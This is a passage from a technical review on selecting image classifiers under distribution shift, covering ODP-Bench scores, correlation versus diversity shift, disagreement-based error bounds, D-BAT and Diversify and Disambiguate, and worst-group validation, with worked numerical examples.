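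Suppose a pool contains 29 shortcut models and one robust model. A score puts the 29 in exactly the right order but ranks the robust model last, when it should be first. The robust model is off by 29 places and each of the others by one, so

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\,(29^2+29)}{30\,(30^2-1)}=0.81.$$

This is well above the 0.7 that Yu and colleagues require, although the score missed the only model worth choosing. Conversely, a score that ranks the robust model first and shuffles the other 29 at random would be ideal for choosing a model, but its correlation would be close to zero. The low correlations on the worst-group datasets are consistent with scores that miss the robust model or scores that find it. The confident errors in the worst groups make it more likely that confidence-based scores miss it, but ODP-Bench doesn't test this.

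Yu and colleagues propose two additional measures that partly address this. One is the share of the ten highest-scoring models (or the top 10%, in a pool of 100 or more) that are actually among the best, and the other is the rank correlation within those models. For one pair of target settings in NICO++, ATC had an overall rank correlation of 0.952, and its ten highest-scoring models included eight of the ten best. Within its ten highest-scoring models, the rank correlation was only 0.455.

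They also trained models on PACS with four methods designed to improve performance on new data. The average correlation over the ten scores was 0.553 for standard training and between 0.569 and 0.620 for the other methods. However, each method had its own pool, so the scores were not used to choose between a model with standard training and one trained another way. PACS also lacks the kind of shift in which a shortcut reverses.

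### Diversity shift and correlation shift

Yu and colleagues point out that earlier papers tested these scores mostly on artificially corrupted images, where the scores do best. Nine of the ten scores were also effective on NICO++, which is more surprising because its photographs show objects against new backgrounds and so it seems similar to Waterbirds. Yu and colleagues think the scores work on NICO++ because the inputs change a great deal while the relation between inputs and labels changes little. A new background doesn't mislead a model much unless the model has learned to associate it with the wrong class.

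Ye, Li and colleagues (2021), in *OoD-Bench*, made this distinction measurable. They separate the features that determine the label from the rest, which they write as $z$. Let $p$ describe the source data and $q$ the target data. Diversity shift comes from features that occur in only one of the two datasets (the set $\mathcal{S}$), such as the style of a sketch when all the training images are photographs. Correlation shift comes from features that occur in both (the set $\mathcal{T}$) but go with different labels:

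$$D_{\text{div}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{S}}|p(z)-q(z)|\,dz,$$

$$D_{\text{cor}}=\frac12\int_{\mathcal{T}}\sqrt{p(z)\,q(z)}\;\sum_y|p(y\mid z)-q(y\mid z)|\,dz.$$

Both lie between 0 and 1. The square root gives little weight to features that are rare in either dataset. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026), which uses the same division, attributes correlation shift to a hidden variable correlated with both the feature and the label. In chest X-rays, this variable could be the hospital, which can be related to both the markers on the image and how ill the patients are.

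In the noisy-label example, the feature $z$ is colour. Each colour appears in half of the cases in both datasets, so there is no diversity shift. For each colour, the probability of each label changes by 0.8 between source and target. Half the sum of these changes over the two labels is 0.8, and averaging over the two colours gives a correlation shift of 0.8. If the target digits were all blue, a colour absent from the source, diversity shift would be 1 and correlation shift 0.

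To estimate correlation shift and diversity shift on real data, Ye and colleagues train a network to tell source examples from target examples, given both the input and the label. They then compare the distributions of the network's internal features in the two datasets. On coloured digits where the colour correlation changed from 0.1 in the source to 0.9 in the target, the method gave a correlation shift of 0.67 and no diversity shift. When the target correlation was 0.5, the correlation shift was 0.34. The method needs target labels, so someone with only unlabelled target data can't use it to check for correlation shift before choosing a score.

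Nine of the datasets that Ye and colleagues measured are also in ODP-Bench. The table shows their estimates next to the rank correlations that Yu and colleagues found.

| Dataset | Diversity shift | Correlation shift | ATC | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.708 | 0.909 |
| OfficeHome (four visual styles) | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Terra Incognita (wildlife cameras) | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.370 | 0.422 |
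| Camelyon17 | 1.07 | 0.00 | 0.296 | −0.637 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to make classifiers fail) | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.503 | 0.197 |
| DomainNet (six visual styles) | 0.43 | 0.08 | 0.841 | 0.433 |
| ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and toys) | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.742 | 0.926 |
| CelebA | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.392 | 0.162 |
| ImageNet-V2 (new test photographs) | 0.01 | 0.49 | 0.993 | 0.996 |

The scores don't consistently do worse where correlation shift is larger. ImageNet-V2 has the largest correlation shift in the table, yet both scores rank models almost perfectly on it. On Camelyon17, where the estimated correlation shift is zero, agreement ranks models largely in reverse. Measurement error may explain some of this, since the estimate of 1.07 for Camelyon17 exceeds the theoretical maximum and has an error margin of 0.80. The two CelebA targets also differ, since Ye and colleagues used equal numbers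 of blond and non-blond men and women, while Yu and colleagues used only blond men.

Still, Ye and colleagues say that the size of a shift doesn't indicate how difficult a dataset is. The formula measures how much the relation between a feature and the label changes, but not whether models rely on that feature. If the change makes every model worse by a similar amount, the better models remain better and the scores still work. For model selection, it matters whether the models that do best on the source lose the most on the target.

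When Ye and colleagues compared training methods on datasets with diversity shift, they mostly chose among trained models by accuracy on held-out source data. On coloured digits and CelebA they used labelled target data instead, because models with very high source accuracy under a correlation shift often have low target accuracy. With models selected this way, standard training reached 29.9% accuracy on the coloured digits, and invariant risk minimization, a method designed to ignore shortcuts, reached 60.2%. On CelebA, standard training reached 87.2% and invariant risk minimization 85.4%. The method that does best on a simple benchmark may therefore have no advantage on real photographs.

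### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) looked for cases where accuracy on the target (out-of-distribution, or OOD) data falls as accuracy on the source (in-distribution, or ID) data rises. Several earlier studies had compared many models and found that the two accuracies usually rise together. One large study, by Wenzel and others, found no clear pattern on some datasets, but it didn't find an inverse relation on any.

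Teney and colleagues started with Camelyon17, a dataset of cancer-tissue images. They took ten networks that the dataset's makers had trained from different random seeds and retrained only the last layer of each, for one to ten passes through the data, with ten seeds for each length. This gave 1,000 classifiers with standard training. Among classifiers built on the same network, longer training generally raised source accuracy slightly and lowered target accuracy.

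The range of source accuracies was narrow, so they also trained last layers in sets of 24, with a penalty that pushed the members of a set to rely on different features. The penalty is the sum, over training images $x$ and pairs of classifiers $g_i$ and $g_j$, of

$$\nabla_h g_i(h)\cdot\nabla_h g_j(h),\qquad h=f(x),$$

where $f(x)$ is the output of the frozen network. Each gradient shows which features the classifier's largest logit is most sensitive to, and the product is small when two classifiers depend on different ones. These classifiers covered a much wider range of accuracies and made the falling trend obvious. In some plots there was also a rising trend, with target accuracy improving up to a point and then declining as source accuracy kept increasing.

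They also reproduced the earlier result. When they kept only the classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical line, with similar source accuracies and widely varying target accuracies, as in the study by Wenzel and others. The falling trends were no longer visible. Using many architectures doesn't necessarily help, because different architectures can learn similar features.

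Teney and colleagues trained ordinary networks on five more datasets with several common methods and recorded accuracy after every epoch. On four of the five, higher source accuracy went with lower target accuracy to some extent. One of the four was Waterbirds, where this trade-off appeared both within single training runs and between methods. Choosing the model or stopping point by source accuracy therefore tended to miss the best target accuracy.

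This may partly explain the agreement score's correlation of −0.637 on Camelyon17. The score mostly ranks models by source accuracy, which is the wrong order if models with higher source accuracy have lower target accuracy. Camelyon17 also has a weak agreement line, which made the estimates unreliable.

The two studies appear to disagree on Waterbirds, since agreement had a positive correlation of 0.473 in ODP-Bench. But they used different pools of models. Yu and colleagues varied architecture and pretraining, and better pretrained weights may improve a model on both datasets at once. Teney and colleagues also compared different stages of the same training run. The relation between source and target accuracy depends on the pool of models as well as the dataset, so a score that works on one pool may not work on another.

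Teney and colleagues also prove that the inverse relation can arise in a simple linear model. Adding a shortcut to the features that the model uses always lowers its source error, and raises its target error if the shortcut changes enough between the two. A small case with invented numbers shows the mechanism. Let the quantity to predict be $y=x+\varepsilon$, where the core feature $x$ and the noise $\varepsilon$ each have variance 1. A shortcut $s$ equals $y$ plus its own independent noise, with variance 0.25 on the source and 4 on the target. The best prediction from $x$ alone is $x$, and its mean squared error is 1 on both datasets. The best source prediction from both features is $x+0.8\,(s-x)$, with an error of

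$$0.2^2\cdot 1+0.8^2\cdot 0.25=0.20$$

on the source and

$$0.2^2\cdot 1+0.8^2\cdot 4=2.60$$

on the target. The shortcut makes the model five times better on the source and 2.6 times worse on the target. It hasn't reversed, since $s$ still rises with $y$ in both datasets, but it has become too noisy for the weight that the model gives it. A noise variance above 1.5 on the target is enough to make the shortcut harmful.

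### Benchmarks that favour source accuracy

If better source accuracy usually goes with better target accuracy on the standard benchmarks, any score that starts from source accuracy will look good on them. This pattern may mean that harmful shortcuts are rare in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) instead argues that many popular benchmarks don't contain shifts in which a shortcut becomes harmful, so they can't measure what they are meant to measure. This would also explain why standard training often achieves the best target accuracy on them.

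According to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a benchmark is a suitable test for shortcuts only if the correlation between the shortcut and the label reverses on the target, or the shortcut becomes sufficiently noisy there, as in the linear example. Benchmarks in which the correlation reverses do not have a strong positive relation between source and target accuracy, so a strong positive relation is a sign that a benchmark is a poor test for shortcuts.

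Using this as a filter is somewhat circular. If researchers keep only the datasets on which source accuracy is a poor guide, then difference of confidences, ATC and agreement-on-the-line will tend to do badly on what remains, because they all use source accuracy. Such a benchmark can show what happens when a shortcut fails, but not how often shortcuts fail. Someone choosing an X-ray model needs to know both, and Teney and colleagues say the frequency of the inverse pattern is difficult to estimate.

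Averaging over a whole target set can also hide the problem. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, argue that the positive relation between source and target accuracy can result from combining different kinds of target example. Suppose model A gets 60% right on 55% of the target examples and 95% right on the rest, while model B gets 65% and 80%. A scores 76% overall and B scores 72%, although B is more accurate on the larger group. If A also has the higher source accuracy, the positive relation holds on the full target set but reverses on that group.

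Salaudeen and colleagues developed OODSelect to find such subsets. In widely used benchmarks, they found subsets where models with higher source accuracy had lower target accuracy, and these sometimes contained over half of the standard target set. Such a search is likely to find at least small subsets by chance, for instance by collecting examples that the stronger models happened to get wrong. Chance is a less likely explanation here because some of the subsets are large and the study found that their examples have something meaningful in common. But OODSelect uses target labels to choose the subsets, so these subsets can't be used to estimate how many hospitals or websites would see a harmful shift.

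The way researchers select models for a benchmark can have the same effect. *Spawrious*, a dog-breed benchmark, is designed so that shortcuts learned in training fail on the test set. In one version, 97% of the bulldogs in one training set and 87% in another appear in the jungle, while all the bulldogs in the test set appear somewhere else. Lynch and colleagues tuned each training method for source accuracy, and every method reached 98% to 99%. On the target, the six methods tested on a small network (ResNet-18) averaged between 60.6% and 71.9% over the benchmark's six versions, with standard training at 63.1%. They reported no correlation between source and target accuracy. Teney and colleagues object that this selection had already removed any model with lower source accuracy, so no correlation could have appeared. Source accuracy would be almost no use for choosing among these models,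 even though they differ by up to 11 points on the target.

A larger dataset wouldn't necessarily remove the shortcut. In *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications*, an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Salaudeen says people tend to assume that standard training on very large datasets guarantees accuracy in deployment. Teney and colleagues argue that more examples from the same biased source only give a more precise estimate of the bias. Examples in which the shortcut fails are more useful. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* (2022) illustrates this with coloured digits, on which ordinary training methods fail when the relation between colour and label reverses. Adding a dataset with the reversed relation made the gap between typical and worst-case accuracy much smaller, while adding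 another in which colour usually matched the label left a large gap.

*When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) runs the same kind of controlled test on language models. It varies the strength of spurious correlations and tests methods for detecting hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The methods use the model's confidence, the consistency of its answers, or its internal activations. The paper finds that spurious correlations undermine hallucination detection. A model that has learned a false association can confidently repeat the same false statement each time, so neither its confidence nor the agreement among its answers would reveal the error.

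## Can a second model trained to disagree expose the shortcut?

Comparing ordinarily trained models doesn't reveal a shortcut that they all share. Another approach is to train a second model to agree with an existing one on source data but disagree with it on target data. If the training succeeds, the source data are compatible with two rules that give different answers on the target data, and the first model may have learned the wrong one.

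Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, use this idea to compute an upper limit on a model's target error without target labels. They wanted a limit because existing estimates, such as ATC, are accurate on average but often overstate a model's accuracy, and they overstate it more when the true accuracy is lower.

### The disagreement discrepancy

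The disagreement discrepancy between a model $f$ and another model $g$ is their disagreement on the target minus their disagreement on the source:

$$\Delta(f,g)=\mathrm{Dis}_T(f,g)-\mathrm{Dis}_S(f,g).$$

Suppose each input has one true label, given by a function $y^*$. Disagreeing with $y^*$ is the same as being wrong, so

$$\mathrm{Err}_T(f)=\mathrm{Err}_S(f)+\Delta(f,y^*).$$

This lemma follows from the definition, but computing its last term requires target labels. Rosenfeld and Garg therefore replace $y^*$ with a critic, a model $g$ trained to make the discrepancy as large as possible. If the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels, putting it in the formula gives an upper bound on the target error. They think this condition is likely to hold because the true labels are fixed in advance, whereas the critic is chosen to maximize the discrepancy.

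The critic has to be simple, because an unrestricted one could agree with $f$ on every source input and disagree on every target input that never occurs in the source, so the bound would often be 100%. Rosenfeld and Garg use a linear classifier on either the features in the network's last hidden layer or its logits. Earlier work suggests that linear classifiers on such features can be accurate even under large shifts, so they expect that a linear critic could roughly match the true labels.

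Their formal assumption is that the critic found by training has at least as large a discrepancy as the true labels. Under this assumption, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$\mathrm{Err}_T(f)\le\widehat{\mathrm{Err}}_S(f)+\widehat{\Delta}(f,g)+\sqrt{\frac{(n_S+4n_T)\log(1/\delta)}{2\,n_S\,n_T}}.$$

The hats mark quantities measured on held-out samples, and the last term allows for sampling error. With 10,000 examples from each dataset and $\delta=0.01$, this term adds 3.4 points. Some target sets in their experiments had as few as 68 examples, and at that size it adds at least 18 points.

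### The bound on the two examples

Without sampling error, a critic that can use both features of the clean-label example does best against the shortcut model by following the core value. The two models then disagree in 10% of source cases and 90% of target cases, so the discrepancy is 80 points. Adding the shortcut model's source error of 10% gives a bound of 90%, which equals its true target error.

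The best critic against the core model uses the shortcut, and the discrepancy is again 80 points. The bound on the core model's error is therefore 80%, although that model is never wrong. Because the bound is high for both models, it hardly distinguishes them.

It does even worse with the mixed model. A linear critic can disagree with that model in only half of the conflicting cases, whether it follows the core value or the shortcut. The discrepancy is then 40 points and the bound is 45%, which equals the model's true error. Picking the model with the lowest bound would mean choosing the mixed model over the perfect one.

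A more flexible critic would not solve this. If it could disagree on any set of inputs, it would disagree on exactly the conflicting ones for all three models, and each discrepancy would be 80 points. The bound would then rank the models by their source accuracy.

| Example | Model | True target error | Bound, critic uses both features | Bound, critic uses the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean-label | core ($r=0$) | 0% | 80% | 0% |
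| Clean-label | mixed ($r=0.6$) | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Clean-label | shortcut ($r=2$) | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Noisy-label | shape | 25% | 65% | 25% |
| Noisy-label | combined | 90% | 50% | 30% |
| Noisy-label | colour | 90% | 50% | 10% |

The last column uses Rosenfeld and Garg's default version, in which the critic's only input is the model's output. With two classes and a single logit, the only useful change a linear critic can make is to move the threshold between predicting −1 and +1. The core model's logits have the same distribution on source and target, so moving the threshold gains nothing and the bound is correctly 0%. Against the shortcut model, the best critic moves the threshold from 0 to 20. It then disagrees on the conflicting cases with a positive shortcut value, which are half of all conflicts, and the bound is 50%. This version ranks the three clean-label models correctly but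 understates the shortcut model's error by 40 points.

In the noisy-label example, shape and colour conflict in 30% of source cases and 70% of target cases, so no critic can achieve a discrepancy above 40 points. The error bound is 50% for the colour model and 65% for the shape model, but their true errors are 90% and 25%. The bound ranks the models in the wrong order, and it is invalid for the colour model because the true error exceeds it.

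The bound fails because the lemma assumes a fixed true label for each input. Here, the same combination of shape and colour can have either label, and the probabilities differ between the two datasets. The colour model's error therefore rises by 80 points, although conflicts become only 40 points more common. Label noise alone wouldn't break the bound for an unrestricted critic. If each combination had the same label probabilities on both datasets, no model's error could rise by more than 40 points.

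A fixed label for each image is a reasonable assumption for Waterbirds, but less safe for X-rays that don't settle the diagnosis.

### Tests on real shifts

Rosenfeld and Garg tested the bound on 11 image datasets. Four were subsets of ImageNet whose target classes contain new subtypes, and the others were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, satellite images, Camelyon17, OfficeHome, DomainNet and VisDA, which goes from computer-generated pictures to real ones. They measured how often the true error stayed at or below the prediction, and how far the prediction was from the true error on average. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, the results were:

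| Method | True error within the prediction | Average distance from true error |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.2% | 10.6 points |
| Difference of confidences | 16.7% | 10.5 points |
| ATC | 30.0% | 6.7 points |
| Bound, critic on logits | 98.9% | 15.0 points |
| Bound, critic on hidden features | 100% | 28.1 points |

The first three are estimates, so we would expect them to fall below the true error fairly often. The logit bound is violated about as often as its setting of $\delta=0.01$ allows. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried making the estimates more cautious by adding a constant learned from the other datasets. ATC then covered 94.4% of cases at the same average distance as the logit bound, but when it failed, it overstated accuracy by almost 9 points, compared with 0.1 for the bound.

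Rosenfeld and Garg did expect violations for networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, which adjust the hidden features until a classifier can't tell source inputs from target inputs. A critic with a large discrepancy could tell them apart, because the inputs on which it disagrees with the model come mostly from the target. A discrepancy of $\Delta$ separates the two datasets with accuracy $(1+\Delta)/2$, so training that prevents this separation also keeps the critic's discrepancy small, whatever the true error is. On these networks, the logit bound held in only 75% of cases, but the bound based on hidden features always held.

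A similar problem could arise with shortcut models. If a network's hidden features contain almost no information about the bird, no linear critic on those features can base its predictions on the bird. The coloured-digit networks of Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues lost some information about the digit, but the X-ray network of Kina and Petersen kept usable information about the disease.

None of the 11 datasets, which don't include Waterbirds, CelebA or coloured digits, was built around a shortcut that reverses. The bound held for accuracy drops of up to 70 points, but the tests don't show whether it holds when a shortcut causes the drop. Rosenfeld and Garg argue that the true labels are never the worst case for a model, since its accuracy would then be 0%, and they ask when that ever happens. Accuracy comes closer to 0% in the worst groups of correlation-shift benchmarks than on ordinary photographs.

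With target labels, one can check the assumption afterwards, because it holds exactly when the bound does, apart from sampling error. Among shifts with at least 500 target examples, Rosenfeld and Garg could confirm it with near certainty in 55.7% of cases for hidden features and 25.7% for logits. The remaining cases are inconclusive.

### A flaw in how critics are trained

The bound depends on how well the search for the critic works. Gradient-based training can't optimise disagreement directly, because two models either disagree on an input or they don't, so researchers train the critic on a smooth substitute. Marchant, Cullen and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Bayes Inconsistency of Disagreement Discrepancy Surrogates* that the usual substitutes are inconsistent when there are more than two classes, meaning that even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible critic, the critic that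 minimises the substitute may not have the largest discrepancy.

The critic can end up agreeing with the model where it should disagree, because the two terms of its loss are mismatched. Rosenfeld and Garg use the standard classification loss on source inputs, to make the critic agree with the model, and a separate loss on target inputs, to make it disagree. If an input is 0.8 times as common in the source as in the target, the critic should disagree there, because it gains more on the target than it loses on the source. But if there are ten classes and the critic starts by giving each a probability of 10%, the agreement term raises the logit of the model's class with a gradient of 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, while the disagreement term lowers it with a gradient of 0.5, so the critic ends up agreeing.

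In general, with $K$ classes, this happens to inputs whose source frequency, as a share of their target frequency, is between

$$\frac{K}{2(K-1)}\quad\text{and}\quad 1.$$

The lower limit is 0.56 for ten classes and 1 for two, so with two classes the range is empty. The bounds in the two small examples are therefore unaffected, as they would be on Waterbirds or CelebA, which also have two classes. With more classes, a critic that misses some of the possible disagreement makes the bound too tight, and the true error may exceed it.

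Marchant and colleagues propose the disagreement loss $-\log(1-g_k(x))$, where $g_k(x)$ is the critic's probability for the class $k$ that the model predicts. It mirrors the agreement loss, $-\log g_k(x)$, and they prove that the combination of the two losses is consistent for any number of classes.

A simple calculation suggests this guarantee needs a condition. For the input above, the combined loss is lowest when $g_k(x)=0.8/1.8$, or 44%. The loss doesn't depend on how the other 56% is divided. If the other nine classes get about 6% each, the model's class is still the most probable, so the critic still agrees. The problem goes away if the critic counts as disagreeing whenever it gives the model's class less than half the probability.

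Marchant and colleagues repeated the tests of Rosenfeld and Garg on 130 combinations of shift and model, and the new loss still found the larger discrepancy in almost 80% of them. It also led to fewer violations of the bound for most values of $\delta$. But when $\delta$ was small, both losses produced more violations than the bound allows, a less favourable result than Rosenfeld and Garg reported.

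They then altered some of the target images to widen the gap between the true error and the bound. In every case where half of the images were altered, the new loss found the largest discrepancy of the three losses tested. They note that the bound's assumption may not hold under such attacks.

A separate test used critics to detect harmful shifts in heart-disease records with five levels of severity. The test flags a shift if a critic can disagree with the deployed model much more on the new patients than on source data. Compared with an earlier loss, the new loss raised the AUROC from 0.82 to 0.91 with ten new patients and from 0.91 to 0.98 with 20.

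### Training the second model as a replacement

A model trained to disagree might also be the better model. Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, propose a method called D-BAT. It trains a first model $f$ in the standard way and then trains a second model $g$ to fit the source labels while disagreeing with $f$ on unlabelled data. For two classes, $g$ minimises

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in S}\ell\big(g(x),y\big)\;-\;\alpha\sum_{x\in T}\log\big(f_0(x)\,g_1(x)+f_1(x)\,g_0(x)\big),$$

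where $\ell$ is the usual classification loss and $\alpha$ sets the weight of disagreement. The expression inside the logarithm is the probability that the two models give different labels, if each picks its label at random according to its own probabilities.

Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, in a simple case, a second model trained to disagree exposes the shortcut. Two yes-or-no features, say colour and shape, both match the label in every source case, and the first model uses colour. In the unlabelled data, colour and shape always conflict. To fit the source data, the second model must follow the features when they agree. To disagree with the first model, it must predict the opposite of colour when they conflict, which is what shape indicates, so it learns shape.

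The tests used datasets with planted shortcuts that match the label perfectly on source data, and three natural datasets. The table shows results for four shortcut datasets and Camelyon17, using unlabelled data similar to the test data. The second column of results is for the better of the two models.

| Dataset | Shortcut | Standard training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, ten classes | colour | 12.3% | 90.2% |
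| Coats and dresses, each joined to a digit | digit | 52.9% | 94.8% |
| Cars and trucks, each joined to a digit | digit | 50.0% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds (average accuracy) | background | 86.0% | 88.7% |
| Camelyon17 | none planted | 80.3% | 93.1% |

The gains were large where standard training had learned only the shortcut, but they depended partly on the unlabelled data. When the unlabelled images showed frogs, cats and other objects instead of cars and trucks, accuracy on the cars and trucks rose only from 50.0% to 58.0%.

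Pagliardini and colleagues also point out that a network can disagree without learning a new feature, by recognising which images are unlabelled and reversing its answer on those. Larger networks do this more easily, so those networks needed a smaller $\alpha$. Their values ranged from 1 down to one millionth. If $\alpha$ is too large and the first model is already good, the second has to make errors to disagree with it.

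Lee, Yao and Finn developed a similar method at the same time. In *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022), they train one network with several output layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the source labels, and each pair of heads has to make statistically independent predictions on the target data. Training enforces this by minimising the mutual information

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\hat y_i,\hat y_j)\;\big\|\;p(\hat y_i)\,p(\hat y_j)\big),$$

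which is zero when knowing the prediction of head $i$ says nothing about that of head $j$. An optional term keeps each head from predicting one label for the whole target set. Lee and colleagues chose independence over disagreement because a head that always gives the opposite answer to another still relies on the same feature.

Pagliardini and colleagues object that independence can also select the wrong model. If the two features conflict in every unlabelled case, a model that follows one always disagrees with a model that follows the other, so the mutual information between their predictions is at its maximum. *Diversify and Disambiguate* minimises mutual information, so it would reject the desired pair.

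*Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) finds that, in a simple setting, the success of both methods depends on how often the shortcut matches the label in the unlabelled data. A version of *Diversify and Disambiguate* that trains its models one after another finds the true rule only when matches and conflicts are equally common. On the same balanced data, D-BAT finds the reverse of the shortcut model, because each matching case on which the two models agree adds a very large penalty.

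In the clean-label example, the shortcut matches the label in 10% of target cases. If one head follows the shortcut and the independence term dominates the other's training, the second head has to agree with the first in half of the target cases. The linear model that does so has a shortcut weight of about $r=0.54$ and is right in 60% of target cases, compared with 100% for the core model. If D-BAT's disagreement term dominated, the second model would always predict the opposite of the shortcut. It would be right in 90% of target cases but only 10% of source cases, so the failure would be detectable from the source labels.

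In practice the penalties have limited weight, which may explain why D-BAT did well on coats and dresses, where the digit was random in the unlabelled data.

### The labels needed to choose

Both methods produce models that fit the source data about equally well but differ on the target, so one still has to choose between them. Pagliardini and colleagues chose the model with the higher accuracy on labelled validation data. On Waterbirds and the datasets with planted shortcuts, those data came from the target distribution or something very close to it. The D-BAT figures above therefore show the accuracy after using target-like labels to choose the model.

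In their method, Lee and colleagues label the target examples on which the heads differ most, 16 by default, and keep the head that gets the most right. They tested this on a harder version of Waterbirds whose source data contain no waterbirds on land and no landbirds on water, so the background predicts every source label. The chosen head had a worst-group accuracy of 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two models. Choosing the better member of an ordinary ensemble the same way gave only 36.0%, because neither member had learned to recognise the birds well. Most of the gain therefore came from training the heads to differ.

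The results were less clear on the usual versions of the benchmarks. With settings tuned on average accuracy, *Diversify and Disambiguate* reached a worst-group accuracy of 81.0% on Waterbirds and 55.0% on CelebA, well ahead of the best competing method (62.5% and 40.6%). But when the researchers tuned every method using group labels, the competing method reached 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA, while *Diversify and Disambiguate* reached 85.6% and stayed at 55.0%.

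The number of heads also matters. In a test with four features that all predicted the source labels, two heads were too few. Four heads did better, but even the best of them reached only 53.4% accuracy on the hardest feature, where guessing gives 50%.

A few labels can be enough to choose between two models if they come from cases where the models disagree. With two classes, each such label matches exactly one of the models. In the clean-label example, one of these labels always identifies the core model. In the noisy-label example, shape is right in 96.4% of the target conflicts, so one label is enough to pick the shape model with that probability, and a majority of three does so 99.6% of the time. Shape and colour agree on 30% of target cases, so labelling those would not help to choose between the models.

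The noisy-label example is difficult for both methods for a different reason: they look for models that fit the source labels nearly as well as possible. The shape model is 15 points less accurate on the source than the colour model, so a method that requires a close fit would never produce it. Lee and colleagues tried a small two-dimensional task in which noise made the correct feature harder to learn, and the heads still found both rules. However, that noise was the same on source and target, and it did not give the shortcut as large an advantage in accuracy as colour has here.

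Someone who knows which feature the model should use may also be able to choose between the heads without any target labels. On images that joined a digit to a car or truck, heat maps showed that one head relied on the digit and the other on the vehicle, even though both gave the same answer. A person who knows that the vehicle determines the label can pick the second head from a single source image. For a chest X-ray, the same check would need a radiologist to recognise that a head relies on the drain. It wouldn't help with shortcuts that have no specific location in the image, such as its overall brightness.

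## What else can choose a model when group labels are few or absent?

Someone who knows which feature is the shortcut can use that knowledge on source data, before any target labels exist. They record the shortcut value of each example in a validation set (labelled source data held out from training) and choose the candidate with the highest worst-group accuracy on it. This is a sound rule if the shift changes only how common each group is. A model's target accuracy is then a weighted average of its group accuracies,

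$$\mathrm{Acc}_T(f)=\sum_g w_g\,\mathrm{Acc}_g(f)\;\ge\;\min_g \mathrm{Acc}_g(f),$$

where $w_g$ is the share of target examples in group $g$. Worst-group accuracy is therefore the lowest accuracy the model can have on any target made up of those groups.

The rule picks the right model in both small examples. In the noisy-label example, the shape model is correct on 75% of every group, while the colour model is always wrong where colour and label conflict. But the rule depends on someone first naming the right feature. Groups defined by colour would also favour the shape model on the alternative target, where colour stays reliable and shape does not, even though the shape model would score 25% there.

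### A small validation set with group labels

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) measured how much group labels matter. Its method trains a network in the standard way for a limited number of passes through the data, collects the training examples it gets wrong, and then trains a second network on data in which those examples appear many times more often. Waterbirds on land made up 1.2% of the Waterbirds training images but 19.1% of the collected errors, so the second network trained on them far more often.

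The training uses no group labels, but someone has to choose settings such as how long to train the first network. If it trains too long, it fits every image and leaves no errors to collect. Liu and colleagues chose settings by average accuracy on the validation set and then by worst-group accuracy, for their own method and two others. One, CVaR DRO, minimises the loss on the hardest share of examples. The other, Learning from Failure, trains a deliberately biased network alongside the main one and gives more weight to examples that are hard for the biased network. The table gives worst-group accuracy on test data.

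| Method | Waterbirds, chosen by average | Waterbirds, chosen by worst group | CelebA, chosen by average | CelebA, chosen by worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR DRO | 62.0% | 75.9% | 36.1% | 64.4% |
| Learning from Failure | 44.1% | 78.0% | 24.4% | 77.2% |
| Just Train Twice | 62.5% | 86.7% | 40.6% | 81.1% |

Standard training reached 72.6% and 47.2% with the settings that were best for the worst group. Just Train Twice, with settings chosen by average accuracy, therefore did worse than this standard training, which does nothing about the shortcut. Choosing by average accuracy tended to favour longer training and weaker regularisation (the penalty that keeps a network's weights small).

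*Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations* (Arefin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists similar CelebA results for selection by average accuracy, with 40.6% for Just Train Twice, 24.4% for Learning from Failure and 47.7% for standard training. The first two match the figures of Liu and colleagues exactly and come from another paper's list, so they don't look like independent confirmation. The paper's new evidence is about its own method, which divides images into regions, clusters the regions into "concepts" such as water or trees, and trains on a sample balanced across concepts. On CelebA, this method reached 88.0% when true group labels decided when to stop training. It reached 81.1% when average accuracy did, which is about seven points lower but still far better than the older methods.

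The validation set can be small. With a tenth of the usual Waterbirds set (119 images), Just Train Twice still reached 86.9%, though it fell to 76.0% with a twentieth. On CelebA it reached 82.2% with a twentieth (993 images). The results depend on how many of these images belong to the worst group. The standard Waterbirds validation set shows each type of bird equally often on land and water. If waterbirds are as common in it as in training, the 119 images include about 14 waterbirds on land, while a sample with the training proportions would include one or two.

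By the same reasoning, the 993 CelebA images include about nine blond men. An accuracy of 80% measured on nine images has a standard error of 13 points, which is too large to separate similar candidates but small enough to reject one that gets only 40% of the group right.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* tested correction methods with little data and with validation sets that kept the strong spurious correlation of the training data. It concluded that having few minority examples made both model selection and tuning settings unreliable. Results from the standard Waterbirds validation set are therefore probably too optimistic for a hospital whose validation images contain the shortcut in its usual proportions.

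### The price of unawareness

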